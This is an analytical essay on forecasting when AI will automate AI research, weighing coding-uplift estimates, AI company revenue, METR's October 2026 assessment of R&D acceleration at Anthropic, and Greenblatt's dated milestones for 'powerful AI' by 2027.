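Steve Newman, who set out the four stages of diffusion in *Lab vs. Life*, made a similar objection. He thought the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in the real world. He considered uplift in AI research the most important part of the forecast, because the explosive part of the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. On that measure, the pace in February was only 17%.

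Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was misleading because they had changed their minds about the starting point. To take an invented example, suppose they had believed that uplift was 1.3x in April 2025 and would reach 1.6x by early 2026, but it actually rose from 1.1x to 1.35x. The actual rise of 0.25 would be close to the 0.3 they predicted. Measured from their assumed starting point of 1.3x, however, the rise would be only 0.05, or 17% of the prediction.

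So uplift has grown faster than the 17% suggests. The lower starting point still matters because uplift has further to go before AI can replace the engineers. In the invented example, if the part of uplift due to AI doubles every five months, the lower starting point delays that replacement by about four months.

Newman and Lifland also drew different conclusions from revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together were then taking in about $60 billion a year. Lifland saw the revenue growth as evidence that many businesses were integrating AI quickly. Newman agreed that the figure was extraordinary for such a young technology, but thought customers would be paying far more if AI were as capable as the benchmarks implied.

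Uplift seems the better measure for the research-first view, since a company can earn a lot from a product that will never run a research program. But even high uplift in coding wouldn't show whether AI can learn to choose good experiments. In August, Brendan Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The AI Futures Project hadn't been tracking research taste as an indicator of timelines. A public test of research taste, repeated with each new model, would be valuable because taste is most of what separates an AC from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

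### Turning uplift into a date

The AI Futures Project's earlier model used METR's time horizon to predict when an AC would arrive. The forecasters had to guess the length of the tasks an AC should be able to complete, and they weren't sure that any finite length was right. In August 2026 they switched their main method to coding uplift, for which the threshold is less uncertain.

An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so uplift minus one measures AI's contribution. The simplest version of the method assumes that this quantity grows exponentially. The number of months until an AC is then

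d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is uplift now, U is the uplift at which a company has an AC, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median inputs were 2x now, 20x for an AC and a doubling time of five months. AI's contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, an AC would arrive in May 2028.

Kokotajlo's published median was November 2027, about six months earlier. In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI automates more of the work. He also gave some weight to the other methods.

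The table applies the simple formula to a range of inputs, keeping 20x as the requirement for an AC.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | AC if AI's contribution doubles every 5 months | AC if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | about May 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2x | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2x | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4x | September 2027 | May 2027 |

AI's contribution is 75 times larger at the highest uplift than at the lowest (3 against 0.04), but the forecast dates differ by less than three years. Errors in measuring today's uplift therefore shift the date fairly little, though a change in the trend would shift it much more.

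### How large is uplift now?

The 1.04x and 1.2x figures come from an experiment in which software developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. METR (2026) estimated speed-ups of 4% and 18%, but warned that the experiment had become unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If these are the people AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate how much AI helps. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't measure time well when a developer ran several agents at once. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

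The 4x is the geometric mean of responses to an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. People are poor judges of how much faster they work, and Anthropic's employees may be unusually enthusiastic about Claude. METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, citing its small sample, its framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

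Code output is another possible measure. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code per engineer but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In METR's analysis of that figure, Thomas Kwa concluded that coding agents alone must be making Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree with this conclusion, which assumes that each line of code is as good as before.

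The surveys are more useful for estimating the doubling time of AI's contribution than its level, because the doubling time would still be right if Anthropic's staff exaggerated the contribution by the same factor each time. Staff reported uplift of 1.25x and then, seven months later, 4x. By those figures, AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind much of the increase, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, deferring partly to researchers who thought progress was slower.

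Another survey implies a much later date. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work. The workers estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The first two figures imply that AI's contribution doubled in about seven months, but the last two imply that it will take about 20 months to double again. At that rate, it would not reach the level of an AC until 2033. These workers aren't all at AI companies, and METR expects gains in value to be smaller than gains in speed. But if growth in AI's contribution slows as the workers expect, the AI Futures Project's method will give dates years too early.

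### Revenue is economic evidence too

The AI Futures Project also uses the leading AI company's revenue to predict when an AC will arrive. Forecasters of short timelines therefore do use economic evidence, though not GDP.

The method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. So far, the leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess what the company's revenue will be when it builds an AC. At the summer's rate of 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold in a year, as Anthropic's had for several years. The forecasters expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold a year as their median for current growth.

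By late 2026 there was more to go on, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public:

- Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. That was 45% more than in the second quarter, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*.
- By 31 October the company was earning at a rate of about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026)).
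- This was $10 billion more than a month earlier, and 11,900 customers were each paying over $100,000 a year (钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026)).

These figures are well above the $35 billion and $45 billion that *AI 2027* and its supplement give for OpenBrain in 2026. Anthropic's second and third quarters total about $28 billion, and a fourth quarter at October's rate would add $20 billion. The company would then exceed both of those amounts even without its first quarter.

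But growth is a little slower than the forecasters assumed in August. A 45% gain per quarter compounds to 4.4-fold over a year, and October's increase works out to just under fivefold. The company warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) noted in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put the combined growth of the leading AI companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold early in 2026. But Todd suspected that Anthropic had grown so fast partly because it was catching up with OpenAI, and that it might now slow to the field's pace.

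Outsiders can check revenue better than almost anything else about an AI company, and it moves much sooner than GDP. Anthropic's sales, at $81 billion a year, are about a quarter of a percent of US GDP. Forecasters have also disagreed about revenue. In a 2025 survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, participants underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, and the forecast in *AI 2027* was closer.

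The weak point is the guess about revenue when an AC arrives. If revenue grew sixfold a year from $81 billion, it would reach $500 billion in about a year and $2 trillion about nine months later, and nobody has a strong reason to prefer either threshold. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers. If a company withheld its best model, as OpenBrain does, its sales could slow just as its research sped up.

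### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Its staff saw scores for unreleased models but didn't test the models themselves.

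The first test was whether progress had sped up. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models had been gaining about 15 points a year. 凤凰网 reported that the gain rose to about 29 points a year after October 2025. METR's main estimate is that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explained in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make its later progress look more like an acceleration than it was. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was only 1.4. One explanation is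 that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, so their earlier scores understated what they could do.

Most of the team still concluded, partly from evidence the public can't see, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

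Their second question was how much of the acceleration AI had caused. METR thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% was due to AI. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

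Lifland and colleagues derived the 1.7x speed-up, which their model had not predicted, from METR's two estimates. A simple calculation gives the same figure. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. Adding this to the original 1 gives 1.7. The next table repeats the calculation with other inputs.

| Progress compared with the old rate | Speed-up due to AI if its share is 80% | If its share is 50% |
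|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.15x |
| 1.4x (models from all developers) | 1.32x | 1.2x |
| 1.9x (METR's main estimate) | 1.72x | 1.45x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 2x |

The lower share is plausible. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster will also give them more chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, progress in algorithms depends on labor to the power 0.55 and on chips to the power 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, chips account for 45% of the gain (measured in logarithms). Tadepalli's full calculation puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but the chips used for experiments are a different input.

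With a share of 50% and the all-developer figure, AI's speed-up falls to 1.2x. That is within the 1.15x to 1.3x that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). So METR's study either overturned the forecasters' model or roughly confirmed Greenblatt's expectation, depending on choices that METR considers uncertain.

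The forecasters also say that a speed-up of 1.7x is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which reaches it in about April 2027. This comparison also depends on their model. If algorithms are half of AI progress, a 1.7x speed-up overall requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast. The scenario's multiplier is about 2 in late 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so by this cruder method Anthropic is roughly on schedule. The results probably differ because, in the forecasters' model, a better algorithm makes models more capable only once a company has trained a new model with it.

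### From faster progress to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backward from METR's result to estimate how much AI has sped up researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. If AI has roughly doubled the pace of overall progress without more training compute, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If researchers and chips matter equally to that improvement, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10x because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

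In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. That is strikingly close to 10x, but METR regarded the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. Cotra's estimate would also be lower if extra chips caused much of the acceleration.

If 10x were also right for coding, the August method would require only one more doubling and would put the arrival of an AC around April 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated that uplift was then 2x. Unless uplift rose extremely fast in the fall, at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

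### When the best evidence is private

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can check the benchmark curve behind the 1.9x figure, but the public version omits most of METR's reasons for crediting AI with 80% of the acceleration. Readers therefore largely have to trust METR for the step from 1.9x to 1.7x. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

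Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible if AI is accelerating research, and a company would have even more reason to hide a more successful method. So the more AI speeds up research, as the research-first view predicts, the less evidence of it companies may be willing to publish.

Anthropic's interests could have biased the result in either direction. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that the company was about to go public, and investors might like to hear that its research had doubled in speed. The same finding could also lead to regulation. METR is funded by donations and kept control of its conclusions, which gives some protection against bias, but it depended on Anthropic for the data.

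Events in August show why outside access matters. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In a private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from July's models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider reading only the public version would have learned this about three months late.

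Some evidence is public. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Anyone can repeat this analysis, but Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, a better kind of model, so it isn't a sign that AI is doing the research. Public scores can also lag behind unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that with released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace, but the unreleased models make that hard to believe.

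The price of renting chips might be a useful public signal too. Todd reasons that if algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips grows slowly, each chip becomes more valuable and prices should rise. But booming demand from ordinary customers would also raise prices.

Company filings may be more useful. In its share prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already passed. To meet the threshold, the company must progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Companies can be sued for misleading statements in a prospectus, so investors have more reason to believe this statement than one in a blog post. If METR or another outside group repeated its study every few months at several companies, using the same measures each time, the public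 could follow the trend even without the underlying data.

### A prediction that can fail on a date

Anthropic made its prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 to the US government in March 2025. Greenblatt, who gave it about a 6% chance, spelled out what would count in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. By his reading, powerful AI could do three things:

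1. It could do virtually all AI research without human help, at least as fast as people would.
2. It could do virtually all the remote research work at any given company or lab in most scientific fields.
3. It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The first test is the most practical because AI companies will automate their own research as soon as they can, and their employees will know whether they have. The other two could take longer to judge, since an AI needs time to learn the details of a job. None of the tests requires firms to have adopted AI, so slow adoption would not explain a failure.

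To test the forecast before July 2027, Greenblatt compressed the schedule of *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027. He then listed what should happen along the way if progress was reasonably smooth.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | — |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
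| June 2026 | almost 3x | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | 5x | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | — | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | — | Does virtually all AI research |

He expected progress to be three to four times slower, so that December 2026 would look like March 2026 in the table.

He also said beforehand that if engineers were working about three times as fast in June 2026 and AI could usually do multi-week tasks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15%. He would also move his median for fully automated AI research to around mid-2029. If 2026 instead went as he expected, he would lengthen his timelines slightly, and he thought Anthropic should then admit that it had been wrong.

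It is still hard to say which of these happened. Anthropic's staff reported 4x in April, ahead of the June milestone, but METR's experiment earlier in the year suggested less than the 1.3x in Greenblatt's schedule for October 2025. The evidence on task length looks closer to his own expectation, since OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed. But Greenblatt also estimated that making engineers 10 times faster would speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%, which is the 1.7x that the forecasters derived from METR's study. If that figure is right, engineers at Anthropic are already past his September milestone and his 6% was probably too low, whereas if AI's true speed-up is 1.2x, his skepticism has held up well.

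His revenue forecast has already proved too cautious. He expected AI companies to be earning about $100 billion a year by May 2027, and Anthropic alone had reached $81 billion by October 2026. The next milestone is due in December. Engineers at Anthropic were still directing and reviewing Claude's work in 2026, and the AI Futures Project, after its large November update, expected a SAR sometime in 2027 rather than by February. If research engineering isn't automated by the end of December, Anthropic will still have six months before Greenblatt's deadline.
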